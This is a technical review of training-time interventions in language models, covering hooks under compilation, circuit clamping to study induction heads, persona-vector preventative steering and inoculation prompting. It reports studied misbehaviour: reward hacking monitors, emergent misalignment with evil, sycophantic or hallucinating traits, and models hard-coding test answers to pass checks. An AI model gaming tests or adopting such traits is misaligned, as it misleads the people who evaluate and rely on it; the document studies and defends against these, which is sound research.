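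graphpatch gets round the module boundary by extracting a graph of the individual operations in a model. Its documentation shows how to zero the result of one multiplication inside an MLP's activation function. If PyTorch can't extract the graph for some part of the model, the library falls back to the inputs and outputs of that part. Its tests used version 4.45.2 of Hugging Face's `transformers`, the standard library of ready-made models, so newer model code may need checking.

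### Hooks and compilation

`torch.compile` speeds up a PyTorch model by turning its Python code into optimized machine code. Singh and colleagues wrote that PyTorch's interpretability frameworks were incompatible with `torch.compile` because they used hooks, and counted this as an advantage of JAX. They cited TransformerLens GitHub issue 413, a 2023 proposal by Alan Cooney to improve the library's performance with `torch.compile`.

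PyTorch itself has now partly resolved the conflict between hooks and compilation. *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023; last updated January 2026) explains that `torch.compile` once ignored hooks. A training run that relied on them to change activations would therefore have done ordinary fine-tuning, with no error. PyTorch now includes forward hooks in the compiled program, provided the user attaches them before compiling and doesn't change or remove them afterwards.

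By default, PyTorch doesn't notice later changes to the hooks. This can spoil an evaluation:

```python
handle = model.layers[19].register_forward_hook(hook)
fast_model = torch.compile(model)

train(fast_model)      # the compiled code includes the hook
handle.remove()
evaluate(fast_model)   # the hook may still be active
```

Evaluating `model` itself avoids the problem, because it shares its weights with `fast_model` but runs without the compiled code. The researcher can also leave the hook attached, store its strength in a tensor, and set that tensor to zero for the evaluation. Setting `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` to `False` also works, because it makes PyTorch check for changed hooks and recompile, but Constable warns that these checks slow the model down.

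Some hooks also cause a *graph break*, where PyTorch splits the compiled program in two and runs ordinary Python in between. This happens with common modules that the compiler treats as single units, and the slowdown can be large, depending on the model. PyTorch also computes all the gradients of a compiled segment together, so gradient hooks on the segment's modules would all run at the end instead of one after another.

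If the compiler can't handle the code in a hook, the researcher can exclude that code from compilation. A contributor to the PyTorch forum thread *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins* got this to work by marking the hooks with `@torch._dynamo.disable`. A reply suggests turning the function into a custom PyTorch operation instead, which avoids the graph break. For a training-time intervention, the operation needs its own backward formula, and a mistake in the formula gives a wrong gradient.

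These rules suit training better than they suit the exploratory work most interpretability tools were made for. Someone exploring a finished model attaches a different hook for almost every run, while a training-time intervention often stays the same for thousands of steps, which PyTorch supports. So compilation explains some lost speed but no longer explains much of why the tools stop at inference.

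### Shared models and hosted fine-tuning

NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a service run from Northeastern University that hosts large open models. *NNsight and NDIF* describes how a researcher can write an experiment with nnsight and either run it locally or send it to the service. The service lets many people study a model that is too large to load on their own machines.

They can do so because they all use the same copy of the weights. If one user's experiment updated those weights, everyone else's results would change. Giving each user a private copy would take up the memory that sharing was meant to save, and full training with Adam would need still more for the gradients and two running averages per weight. A small trainable intervention is more feasible, because a vector or an adapter can belong to one user while the shared weights stay frozen. pyvene can also wrap an nnsight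 model, but Stanford NLP's undated guide *NDIF Integration* describes remote execution as still under construction.

Commercial fine-tuning services typically let the customer upload examples, choose a few settings and use the tuned model. The forward passes run on the provider's machines, where the customer can't attach a hook. Some services also let customers supply their own loss, but a loss computed from the model's output probabilities can't change what a middle layer receives. A provider could accept a vector, a layer and a strength as extra settings without revealing any weights, but the customer would still need a way to get activations to compute the vector.

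### Is a short hook enough?

Arguably, none of this needs a special tool. According to graphpatch's own documentation, module hooks come with PyTorch and work on existing models without changes to their code. The hook in the earlier training loop takes about ten lines. Nadaf used hooks to remove a subspace during fine-tuning, and Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues added trainable vectors with a small module of their own.

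The objection is right for adding a vector to the residual stream, or projecting a direction out of it, on a single GPU. A library would attach much the same hook, and PyTorch would compute the same gradient. Using the library could also make the code harder to check, because the user would have to find out whether it detaches any tensors.

Lloyd responded to a similar argument about ROME by saying that the hook works because of the particular intervention and the way the programmers happened to write the model. The same is true of training. The ten lines aren't enough when the target is an attention pattern inside fused code, when training uses memory-saving recomputation or several GPUs, or when a separate engine generates the text. Each research team then has to solve these problems again, and because most possible mistakes leave the loss looking normal, readers of its paper can't easily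 tell whether it solved them correctly.

A model's saved weights don't include the hook, so researchers have to share an intervention separately. *pyvene* stores interventions as configuration files, so another researcher can load the same change at the same place. This is better than a description in a paper when a method depends on a layer, a strength and a set of token positions.

### What a training-ready tool would need

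Parts of such a tool already exist, but they are spread over several libraries.

| Requirement | Closest existing part |
|---|---|
| Reach any intermediate value, including values inside a layer's code | graphpatch's graph of operations |
| Save the intervention and make it visible in the model | pyvene's configuration files; Penzai's inserted layers |
| Let the user choose whether gradients pass through the change, stop or go to another run | Stop-gradient code that the researcher writes |
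| Apply the same change in the forward pass, in any recomputation and on every GPU | Each team's own training code |
| Apply the same change in the engine that generates text | vLLM Hook, for the engine only |
| Switch the intervention off reliably | The temporary blocks in graphpatch and TDHook |
| Confirm that the gradient is right | Finite-difference tests that the researcher runs |

Combining these parts would take some redesign. In graphpatch's example, the change is active only inside a block that contains the forward pass, and the backward pass runs after the block ends. This is usually correct, but with activation checkpointing it would cause the recomputation error described earlier. A training tool would therefore have to keep the block open longer.

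The tool should also be able to apply different interventions to different examples in a batch. pyvene comes close, since Wu shows how to configure several interventions and skip some in a given call. A researcher could use this to train on a mix of changed and unchanged passes, for example so that the finished model works with or without a steering vector.

The most useful addition would probably be a built-in test. Before training starts, the tool could run one batch at zero strength and one at full strength, list the weights that receive a gradient, and check a few gradients against finite differences. It could then save the results with the intervention's configuration so other researchers could inspect them.

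### A loop that watches training and responds

So far, the researcher has decided on the intervention before the run begins. Barez and colleagues propose a more ambitious arrangement, in which measurements during the run determine when to step in. It has four steps:

1. **Monitor** a chosen quantity at successive checkpoints. This can be the score on a test of one capability, or a *progress measure*, a number computed from the model's internals that tracks a mechanism as it forms.
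2. **Define** an acceptable range for that quantity in advance, along with the response if it leaves the range.
3. **Intervene** when that happens. The options they list include changing the mix of training data, filtering out unwanted data, making a targeted change to the architecture or the regularisation, and returning to an earlier checkpoint before resuming with the new setup.
4. **Re-evaluate** the model to verify that the intervention suppressed the capability and that it doesn't come back with further training.

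They report that no published system runs this loop end to end at scale, although separate studies have demonstrated individual steps. They also write that work on persona vectors, directions in the activations that correspond to character traits, carries out each step for fine-tuning. That work tracks a trait during fine-tuning, limits it by steering and flags training data likely to cause it. The two statements are compatible because having a method for each step is different from having a system that monitors a large run and acts on the results.

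Monitoring may be the hardest step. Researchers usually derive a progress measure from a mechanism they have analysed in a finished model, then apply it to that model's earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence for early warning signs is retrospective in this way. Monitoring a new run requires a measure taken from a previous model and an acceptable range that still holds for the new run. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that capabilities usually appear at similar stages in runs with different random seeds, but that some runs differ substantially. A range based on one earlier run could therefore raise false alarms or miss a real change.

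Barez and colleagues describe a model that uses measurements from training to predict *reward hacking*, where a system earns high scores while the quality of its work falls. The model's predictions reached 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model could serve as the monitoring step, but someone would still have to decide which output should trigger a response and what the response should be.

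Barez and colleagues don't list activation changes among the options under the third step, though they would fit there. In the Qwen experiment, for example, a system could measure every hundred steps how far the residual stream lies along the evil direction, and start adding the evil vector if the average rose too far. The software would have to measure the activation before adding the vector. In the four-weight network, the amount of v in the activation is 2, but a monitor placed after an intervention that adds 3v would read 5, so the intervention would appear to have made the problem worse.

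If the system restarts from an earlier checkpoint in a new process, it has to attach any hooks again, or the run will continue as ordinary fine-tuning.

The fourth step matters because training on the same data still strengthens the trait after the vector is removed. In the four-weight network, training the upstream weights with 3v added left an output of 2 without the vector. The target is still 5, so further training without the vector pushes those weights up again. A system that switched the vector off as soon as the measurement was back in the acceptable range could keep turning it on and off for the rest of the run. To avoid this, it would have to keep the vector on until training ended or change the data as well.

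## Clamp activations to find out how a circuit forms

A *circuit* is a set of components in a network that together carry out one computation. A researcher can clamp one part of a circuit from the first training step to find out how easily the other parts learn once that part is in place. This helps show which parts delay the others, at least in small networks. Singh and colleagues used this method to study induction heads.

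### Induction heads and the sudden drop in loss

After "A B C A B", an induction head predicts C. It relies on a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer, which copies each token into the next position. The position that holds C therefore also holds a record of B. At the final B, the induction head attends to the position with a record of B and copies C from there to the output.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues followed language models through training and found that induction heads form abruptly. Barez and colleagues put the change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens in those models. Before the change, the models predict from token frequencies and gain nothing from the earlier "A B". During the change, they become much better at *in-context learning*, using information in the input to do a task without changing the weights. The overall loss curve shows only a small bump because it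 averages over everything the models are learning. On a task that requires induction, the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops sharply.

Singh and colleagues reproduced the plunge in their two-layer transformer, which has eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. They trained it on the image-labelling task described earlier, with sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A". There are 50 handwritten characters and five labels. Each character's label changes at random from sequence to sequence, so the network can't memorise it.

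The loss first settles at about 0.69 (ln 2), which is the loss of a network that gives each of the two labels in the sequence a probability of one half. The loss then drops to almost zero, and accuracy reaches 99.99%. The network also handles characters and label pairs that it never saw in training, so it has learned a general procedure.

All eight heads in the second layer end up behaving like induction heads to some degree. Head 3, the strongest, reaches 98% accuracy with the other seven switched off, but those seven reach about 98% without it. Switching off any other single head after training has almost no effect. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that most of them do nothing.

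Singh and colleagues tested whether the network needs the spare heads to learn by training it eight more times, each time with only one second-layer head active. Every head learned the task by itself, but the loss dropped later than in the full network. In further runs with head 3 and one other head active, the loss curve nearly matched that of the full network. The extra heads speed up learning even though the finished network can do without them.

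The drop still occurs in the single-head runs, so at least part of its cause must lie within the circuit that serves that one induction head. This rules out the explanation given by Barez and colleagues, who attribute the drop to the combined effect of many heads that each develop gradually.

### A product of three parts

Singh and colleagues illustrate a possible cause with a toy model, in which gradient descent learns three vectors, a, b and c. The loss compares every product of their entries with the correct product:

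L = ½ Σ (aᵢ\* bⱼ\* cₖ\* − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

The stars mark the true values, and the sum runs over all combinations of i, j and k. Each vector stands for a circuit part that is useless without the other two.

The mechanism is easiest to see when each vector has a single entry. If the true values are all 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent moves a at a speed of bc(1 − abc). If a, b and c all start at 0.1, this speed is about 0.01 at first because b and c are small. The other two start just as slowly, so each part learns slowly until the others have grown. With a learning rate of 0.01, the loss takes about 810 steps to fall from 0.50 to 0.38, then only about 140 more to fall to 0.04.

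If b and c are clamped at 1, a moves at a speed of 1 − a. It starts 90 times faster, and the loss falls by about 2% at every step, which gives a smooth exponential curve. If only c is clamped, a and b still slow each other down, so the loss has a shorter plateau and then drops. Singh and colleagues' simulations with full vectors show the same three kinds of curve.

The plateau occurs because the loss has a *saddle point* where all three vectors are zero. The loss is flat there, with some directions leading down and others up. In the one-number version, raising all three factors from 0 to a small value ε lowers the loss by only about ε³. With two factors, the loss would fall by about ε², which is much more when ε is small. More interacting parts therefore make the plateau flatter and longer.

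This suggests that a researcher could take a real circuit apart by clamping more and more of it until the rest learns along a smooth exponential curve. That curve is a sign that the unclamped part has no interacting parts left.

### The clamps on the transformer

For these experiments, Singh and colleagues used the network with only head 3 active in its second layer. An attention head compares a *query*, which represents what a position is looking for, with each position's *key*, and then copies the *values* of the positions that match. They divided the circuit into five steps:

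1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token into the current position.
3. Head 3 reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. It matches the query to the right key.
5. It copies the label at that position to the output.

The table shows what they clamped. The layer-1 clamp is the two-pass construction described earlier.

| Clamp | How it works | Left to learn | Loss curve |
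|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop |
| Previous-token attention | One first-layer head always puts all its attention on the previous token | All the other steps | Nearly the same |
| All of layer 1 | Head 3 computes its attention from an ideal first-layer output and copies from the original tokens | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop that takes about 38% as long |
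| Matching | Head 3 puts all its attention on the correct label | Copying | Smooth exponential |
| Copying | Head 3's attention scores for the two labels become the network's output scores for those labels | Layer 1 and matching | Short plateau, then a drop that takes about 25% as long |
| Layer 1 and copying | Both clamps together | Matching | Close to exponential |

The first clamp had little effect, which is surprising because researchers often track attention to the previous token as a sign that induction heads are forming. Clamping several first-layer heads to this pattern also made little difference. Clamping all eight made learning much slower, and Singh and colleagues suspect this is because some of those heads normally help with copying.

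The other clamps narrow down the cause. The plateau and drop remain when layer 1 is supplied, so matching and copying must still interact. The network learns copying smoothly when matching is supplied, so copying probably has no interacting parts of its own. A plateau remains when copying is supplied, but it nearly disappears when layer 1 is supplied too. Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact: layer 1, matching and copying. Earlier work had suggested the first two, but researchers had often assumed that copying was easy.

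The evidence is weaker for layer 1 than for the other two. None of these clamps supplies both matching and copying while layer 1 learns, so the experiments don't show whether layer 1 would follow a smooth curve by itself. Singh and colleagues also judge the curves by their shape, so readers might disagree about whether a curve is "close to exponential". The main results, however, held across five random initialisations.

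### More characters and more labels

The division into subcircuits also explains a result that Singh and colleagues hadn't used to identify the subcircuits. Training on more characters delays the drop in loss, and so does training on more labels. The two delays look alike in the whole network's loss curve, but the clamped runs show that they have different causes.

Adding characters slows the learning of matching but not copying, whereas adding labels slows copying considerably, but not matching. This makes sense, since the network has to tell more characters apart to match and reproduce more labels to copy. Both changes slow learning when only layer 1 is clamped, so measuring the formation of the induction head as a whole would not have shown that one affects matching and the other copying.

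With some initialisations, the unclamped network learned 15 labels as quickly as 10, so the number of labels has a less regular effect than the number of characters. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they did not test this.

### Why they clamped activations instead of weights

Singh and colleagues decided against supplying a trained first layer with frozen weights because the second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same random initialization. The difference in speed appeared even though all three first layers they tried had learned to attend to the previous token and copy it.

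The likely reason is that a first layer can write its record of the previous token into many subspaces of the residual stream, and the second layer has to learn which one to read from (step 3 of the circuit). If both layers come from the same initialisation, the second layer's starting weights already suit the subspace that the first layer learned to use. Freezing the weights therefore supplies some of step 3 along with steps 1 and 2, and how much of step 3 it supplies depends on the random seed.

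Clamping an attention pattern avoids this problem because the pattern only specifies which positions a head attends to, so its meaning doesn't depend on which subspaces the network uses.

### What saved checkpoints missed

A progress measure can track part of a circuit without any new training. For example, a researcher can take each saved checkpoint of an ordinary run, give head 3 a perfect attention pattern and measure the loss. The loss shows how well the network can copy at that point in training.

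This can mislead because the progress measure reflects how fast a learned while the other parts slowed it down. In the unclamped one-number version of the toy model, a rises only from 0.1 to 0.2 in 500 steps, because b and c are too small for it to learn quickly. If the researcher then sets b and c to 1, the loss is 0.32, not far below the 0.41 that the same test would give at the start. Clamping b and c to 1 from the start shows how fast a can learn when they don't slow it down. In that run, a is above 0.99 by step 500 and the loss is almost zero.

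The same thing happened in the transformer. Singh and colleagues supplied either a perfect induction pattern or a perfect previous-token pattern at each checkpoint. Both measurements dropped suddenly. The measurements showed that copying is quicker to learn than the rest of the circuit, but they did not show that copying is a single smooth process while the rest contains interacting parts.

Clamping gives this extra information but takes roughly three times as much compute per iteration as a progress measure. This ratio doesn't apply to ordinary training, which also needs a backward pass.

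### Does the clamped network learn in the same way?

The argument from clamping assumes that the remaining parts have the same problem to solve as in the ordinary network, but without waiting for the clamped part to form. There are several reasons to doubt this.

A clamp can make the task easier. In an ordinary network, the current token and the record of the previous token share one residual stream, and the second layer has to separate them. The layer-1 clamp provides them separately. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it strengthens their result, because a sudden drop remains even in the easier task. That argument is good for clamped runs that still have a plateau, but it doesn't help when the curve becomes smooth, as it nearly does with layer 1 and copying both clamped, because the easier task could be part of the reason for the smoothness.

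The clamp can also change how the network does a computation. In the finished network, removing the first layer's contribution to what the second layer copies, while keeping the attention patterns, reduces accuracy to 55%. So the network normally copies labels partly through the first layer. The layer-1 clamp makes head 3 copy from the original tokens instead, so the copying that develops under this clamp differs slightly from the ordinary network's.

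A clamp can produce a solution that ordinary training doesn't find. Singh and colleagues fixed one head's attention entirely on the *wrong* label while leaving the other heads active. The network still learned smoothly, by copying both labels and then subtracting the wrong one. This "anti-induction" solution sometimes appears in ordinary training with two labels, but not with more. Their explanation is that a partly formed version works poorly across different pairs of labels, so the gradient does little to push the network towards it. The clamp removes that obstacle by providing the finished attention pattern.

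A smooth curve therefore shows that the rest of the network can learn easily once the clamped part is in place, but not that ordinary training follows the same route. The evidence for that is stronger if the clamped runs also predict something about ordinary training, as the different effects of characters and labels do.

Varying the strength of the clamp is a useful check. Singh and colleagues split a head's attention between the correct and the wrong label. As they raised the correct label's share from a half to one, the curve's plateau and drop gradually gave way to a smooth exponential. This makes the smooth curve less likely to be an oddity of the perfect attention pattern.

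### Smeared keys and syntactic attention

Olsson and colleagues had already used a different method to change how a circuit forms. They altered their models' architecture by "smearing" the keys, so that each position's key also included some of the previous position's key. This gives every head the information that a previous-token head would normally supply. According to Barez and colleagues, one-layer models with smeared keys gained an in-context learning ability that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier.

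This fits the idea that the previous-token part delays the rest of the circuit. It can also be reconciled with Singh and colleagues' first clamp, which hardly changed the curve. That clamp supplied only the attention pattern, so the network still had to learn what to copy. Smeared keys also supply the previous token's content, so they are closer to the clamp on all of layer 1.

Masked language models learn to fill in missing words. During training, some of their attention heads come to link grammatically related words, and the models' grammatical abilities improve soon afterwards. Angelica Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that suppressing these attention patterns delayed the improvement. Singh and colleagues classify this as an intervention through the loss, which uses a penalty to discourage the pattern instead of fixing it directly with a clamp. With a penalty, it is harder to tell how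 much of the delay comes from the missing attention and how much from the extra loss term.

### An ability that forms and then fades

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) extended the method to a network that can solve its task in more than one way. They used a similar transformer, but each of 12,800 kinds of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either read the answer from the context, as before, or remember it.

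The network first learns to read the answer from the context, then loses this ability with further training. It switches to a mixed strategy that relies on memorized pairs of characters and labels but works only if the correct label is present in the sequence. The second layer hardly changes during the switch, while the first-layer heads shift their attention from the previous token to the current one.

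The main experiments in the 2025 paper clamp weights. The researchers trained a network on data that only in-context learning can solve, and it spent a long time on a plateau. When they gave it a fixed second layer and output layer from the end of the earlier run, it learned quickly. So parts that serve the later, mixed strategy can also help in-context learning form. In a stricter version, the fixed weights came from a network for which in-context learning had never been useful. These weights helped only if taken from a middle stage of that network's training, between about 10 and 32 million sequences. The 2024 result about random seeds applies here too, since the size of such a speed-up may depend on whether the two halves of the network started from matching weights.

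Two further experiments clamp activations. In one, Singh and colleagues prevented all the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token. In-context learning never appeared, but the mixed strategy developed almost as usual, so the mixed strategy doesn't depend on in-context learning appearing first.

The other experiment shows most clearly what intervening during training adds. In checkpoints from the period when in-context learning was strongest, switching off first-layer heads 1, 4 and 7 reduced it to chance. The researchers then retrained the network from the same initial weights with those three heads switched off throughout. In-context learning still appeared, only slightly later, so training could produce it without the heads that the first network depended on.

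### Supplying attention, or helping a rival circuit

Later experiments on other tasks also suggest that attention is the slow part. Gopalani and Hu (2025) report in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* that intervening directly on attention in small transformers significantly changes how long the loss plateau lasts.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, applied a similar intervention to tasks in which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one task, each cell in a row changes according to a rule that depends only on its neighbours, and the network has to infer the rule from earlier rows. With 512 cells per row, an ordinary transformer made no progress in 10,000 steps. They then added a constant to the relevant cells' attention scores before the softmax that turns scores into attention weights. This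 shortened the plateau to about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

This constrains the network less than a clamp does. The network's own scores still affect the pattern, so the query and key weights still receive gradients and can refine or override the suggested pattern. It has the same weakness as a clamp, though, because the network never has to find the relevant cells itself.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) intervened on the competition between two circuits in a two-layer transformer. The model predicts sequences generated by a fixed set of random processes. It can either memorise the processes or use a form of induction head to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. It memorises when there are fewer than about 94 processes and develops the induction head when there are more.

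They suspected that the boundary depends on which circuit learns faster, and tested this in two ways. When they fed the identity of the current process into the second layer's MLP, memorising became easier and the boundary rose about tenfold. When they weakened the gradient for previous-token attention and left the forward pass unchanged, the boundary roughly doubled. The first result is larger but harder to interpret, because the network receives information that it would otherwise have to work out. Weakening the gradient changes only the speed of learning, so that result is better evidence for their hypothesis.

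Gibson and colleagues also derived a mathematical account of the plateau that resembles the toy model. The two most important quantities are the strength of first-layer attention to the previous token, δ, and the strength of second-layer matching, β. A rough calculation suggests that near the plateau the loss depends only on their product, so neither affects the loss while the other is zero. In a more careful calculation, small correlations in the data push both upwards from the start. As the researchers had predicted, when they removed the correlation that pushes δ, δ grew in proportion to the square of training time instead of linearly. Copying isn't a separate obstacle in this simplified model, because the model's output is built directly from the tokens it attends to.

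Restricting a network during training can also test a numerical prediction about a single circuit. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied a network that passes through three circuits as it learns to infer a task from examples. The second circuit uses the labels in the context but ignores which items they belong to. In a simplified version with two tasks, each item has two possible labels, and if one of them already appears in the context, the other must be the answer. With nine kinds of item and four examples, this happens half the time. The circuit has to guess between the two labels the rest of the time, so it should reach 75% accuracy. When the researchers isolated this circuit with a mask during training, its accuracy closely matched the theory for several numbers of items.

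Researchers can also influence how a circuit forms without changing activations. *Patterning* (2026) changes how much individual training tokens count towards the loss. Suppressing the tokens most relevant to induction almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while giving those tokens more weight made the heads form sooner and become stronger. This method doesn't require researchers to specify any internal values, but it can't supply one part of a circuit while the others learn.

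### Large language models

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have clamped part of a circuit while a large language model learns to find out how the circuit forms. Barez and colleagues describe none in their discussion of learning dynamics, and Baherwani and colleagues list attention interventions during training as future work.

Baherwani and colleagues tested the idea on saved checkpoints of Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million weights. For a given task, they found the checkpoint at which a model first gave the right answer, then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from that checkpoint into the one before it. This recovered most of the improvement between the two checkpoints, so the earlier one largely lacked the right attention patterns. But the model wasn't trained with the copied patterns in place, so the experiment doesn't show whether supplying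 them earlier would have made the rest of the circuit form faster.

That experiment is hard to run because of the compute it requires and because ordinary text, unlike the synthetic tasks, has no single correct attention pattern. A researcher could get around the second problem by taking the patterns of a few heads from late in one training run, then restarting the run from an early checkpoint with those heads clamped to these patterns. Because the patterns depend on the text, the researcher would have to run the later checkpoint alongside the model to compute them for every training batch.

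## Add a trait direction during fine-tuning so the weights do not learn it

Steering a model while fine-tuning it can take little compute, unlike clamping part of a circuit in a large language model. Each of Grant and colleagues' runs on 4,681 examples took about 15 minutes on one GPU. Researchers usually steer during fine-tuning to control what the model learns, because fine-tuning can teach a model more than its developers intended. For example, models trained to write insecure code may also start to express anti-human views in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Preventative steering is meant to stop such side effects by adding a vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards.

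### Computing a persona vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced the method, along with an automated way to compute a *persona vector* for any character trait. The pipeline takes the trait's name and a short description and generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. As with the evil vector described earlier, the persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations over its answers to the two sets of prompts, which cancels out most of what the answers have in common. The researchers tested the vectors by adding them to the activations of finished models. The evil vector led to unethical suggestions, the sycophancy vector to flattery and the hallucination vector to invented facts.

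The subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, which may include more than the trait. Grant and colleagues had this problem with Qwen3-4B, which refused nearly all requests to be evil. None of its 1,000 answers counted as evil, so the vector separated refusals from ordinary answers. Steering with this vector produced incoherent text, and adding it during fine-tuning gave no protection. They solved the problem by running Qwen3-4B on answers from a larger Qwen model and computing the vector from the resulting activations.

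### Steering during training instead of afterwards

The Anthropic researchers fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on datasets that induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Some of the data didn't look dangerous. For example, a model trained on maths problems with mistaken answers showed all three traits.

They then compared two remedies. Subtracting the persona vector from the finished model's activations reduced the trait but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during fine-tuning limited the trait with little or no loss on MMLU, probably because subtraction disturbs every answer the model gives, whereas a model trained with preventative steering runs without any vector.

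Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine. The vector produces the personality change that would fit the training data, so training no longer has to change the weights to produce it.

In a follow-up, the researchers tested whether steering also stops a model from learning what it should. They taught the Qwen model 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. Subtracting the vector after training and preventative steering could each bring hallucination back to its original level, but subtraction cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%, while preventative steering left it at 79%.

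Developers often don't know whether their data will induce a trait, so the researchers also tried preventative steering on data that don't. They used correct medical advice and the model's own answers. MMLU scores hardly changed. The evil score stayed near zero, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. In a smaller test, they added the evil vector at strength 3 while training on the correct medical advice. The model's MMLU score was 72.3 with steering, 68.8 without it and 72.4 before fine-tuning. Medical errors fell from 12% to 4% with or without steering. These results suggest that the method is fairly safe as a precaution, although neither test would detect the loss of a harmless habit, such as a writing style.

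### The gradient along the vector reverses

To find out how preventative steering works, Grant and colleagues measured the gradient at layer 20 of the Qwen model before any fine-tuning. They computed the cosine

C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

at each token and averaged it. Because of the minus sign, C is positive when gradient descent on the activation would add more of v (an *amplifying* signal) and negative when it would remove some (an *attenuating* one).

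On malicious training data, C along the evil vector was 0.0122. Adding the vector at strength 2 changed it to −0.0214. Both values are small, but two random directions in a residual stream with 3,584 entries typically have a cosine of only about 0.017, positive or negative. Such random values would largely cancel when averaged over the tokens of 200 training sequences.

Adding a random vector of the same length also makes the gradient push back against the added vector, even more strongly than adding the evil vector does. But the data weren't pushing the model along the random direction, so there was nothing useful to reverse. Training with the random vector left 98% of the evil score that ordinary fine-tuning produced, and training with a sycophancy vector left 95%.

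The reversal is strongest at the start of training. With the vector on, C moved towards zero over the run, from −0.0226 to −0.0040, as the weights adapted to the vector. With the vector off, C for the same weights grew from 0.0122 to 0.0308, so by the end the data would have pushed the unsteered model towards the trait harder than before training.

Fine-tuning with the vector also moved the model's activations 7.0 units away from evil along this direction, measured with the vector removed, whereas ordinary fine-tuning moved them 5.7 units towards it. The weights had learned to counteract the vector, as in the four-weight network.

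Adding the vector during training can also reduce a trait that the model already has, which shouldn't happen if the vector only spares the weights from learning the trait. Grant and colleagues started from a model with an evil score of 91.7 and trained it further on the same malicious data. At strength 2, the steered model ended 61.0 points below one that continued training without steering. The reduction ranged from 8.9 points at strength 0.5 to 88.4 at strength 9.

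### How much of the protection comes from the reversal

In the gradient edits described earlier, forcing the sign of the signal could block the trait or create it, so the signal's direction matters. Grant and colleagues also made these edits while steering, again training for one epoch on malicious data.

| Edit to the gradient along the evil vector | Evil score without steering | Evil score with steering |
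|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 23.6 |
| Force it to attenuate | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Force it to amplify | 96.1 | 91.5 |
| Remove it | 89.6 | 43.2 |

The reversal is one of several causes of the protection. Removing this component raised the steered score only to 43.2, so about 70% of the protection remained. If the reversal were the only cause, the score would have risen to about 90.

The others may lie in the rest of the gradient, since at most about 8% of the change that steering makes to the gradient, measured by squared size, is along the evil direction. Grant and colleagues haven't identified which of the remaining changes matter.

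The forced edits are also much cruder than steering. Forced amplification on malicious data reduced the coherence of the model's answers from 89.4 to 31.0 out of 100, so some of the highest evil scores come from badly damaged models. With forced attenuation, coherence was 81.8 after one epoch but zero after three. By then, the model's average position along the evil direction had moved from −22.8 to −859.8, whereas with ordinary steering it settled at −30.2.

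With steering, the push along the vector fades once the weights compensate for it, whereas the forced edit keeps pushing the same way at every step. A large enough steering vector still causes the same collapse, and steering at strength 100 moved the model to −862.0.

### Does the vector "explain away" the trait?

If the vaccine explanation is right, adding the vector should lower the loss on malicious data. The vector would account for the trait in the answers, so the model should predict those answers better and leave less for the weights to learn.

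This holds only for weak steering. Without steering, the average loss on the answers was 3.703. Adding the evil vector lowered the loss at strengths up to 1, most at 0.75. At strength 2 the loss was 3.968, slightly above the 3.938 for a random vector of the same length. Yet the protection kept improving, as the evil score fell from 63.3 at strength 1 to 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9.

The chain rule, applied earlier, links these losses to the reversed gradient. The loss is lowest at the strength where the gradient along the vector, summed over token positions, switches from amplifying to attenuating. Grant and colleagues checked this on 44 curves, covering two vectors, two datasets and several prompts. The summed gradient changed sign within 0.06 of the strength with the lowest loss. The average cosine C changes sign at a slightly different strength because it weights every token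 equally, however small its gradient.

A rising loss and an attenuating gradient are therefore signs that the vector supplies more of the trait than fitting the data requires. "Explaining away" reasonably describes steering below the strength that minimizes the loss. Above that strength, the weights learn to counteract the excess, which also explains why strong steering can remove an existing trait. The vaccine explanation could still be partly right at higher strengths if the vector lowers the loss on words that express the trait while raising it elsewhere. Grant and colleagues leave this open.

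### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* applies the same idea through text. The developer adds an instruction to each training example telling the model to show the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when using the model. This requires no access to activations, so it works even with a commercial fine-tuning service.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When they added the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the training data, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Another prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow task in each one, such as writing insecure code.

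Another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested the method in four other settings. In one, the training data contained programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. Asking for such programs in the training prompts made the model less likely to write them when the prompt didn't ask for them.

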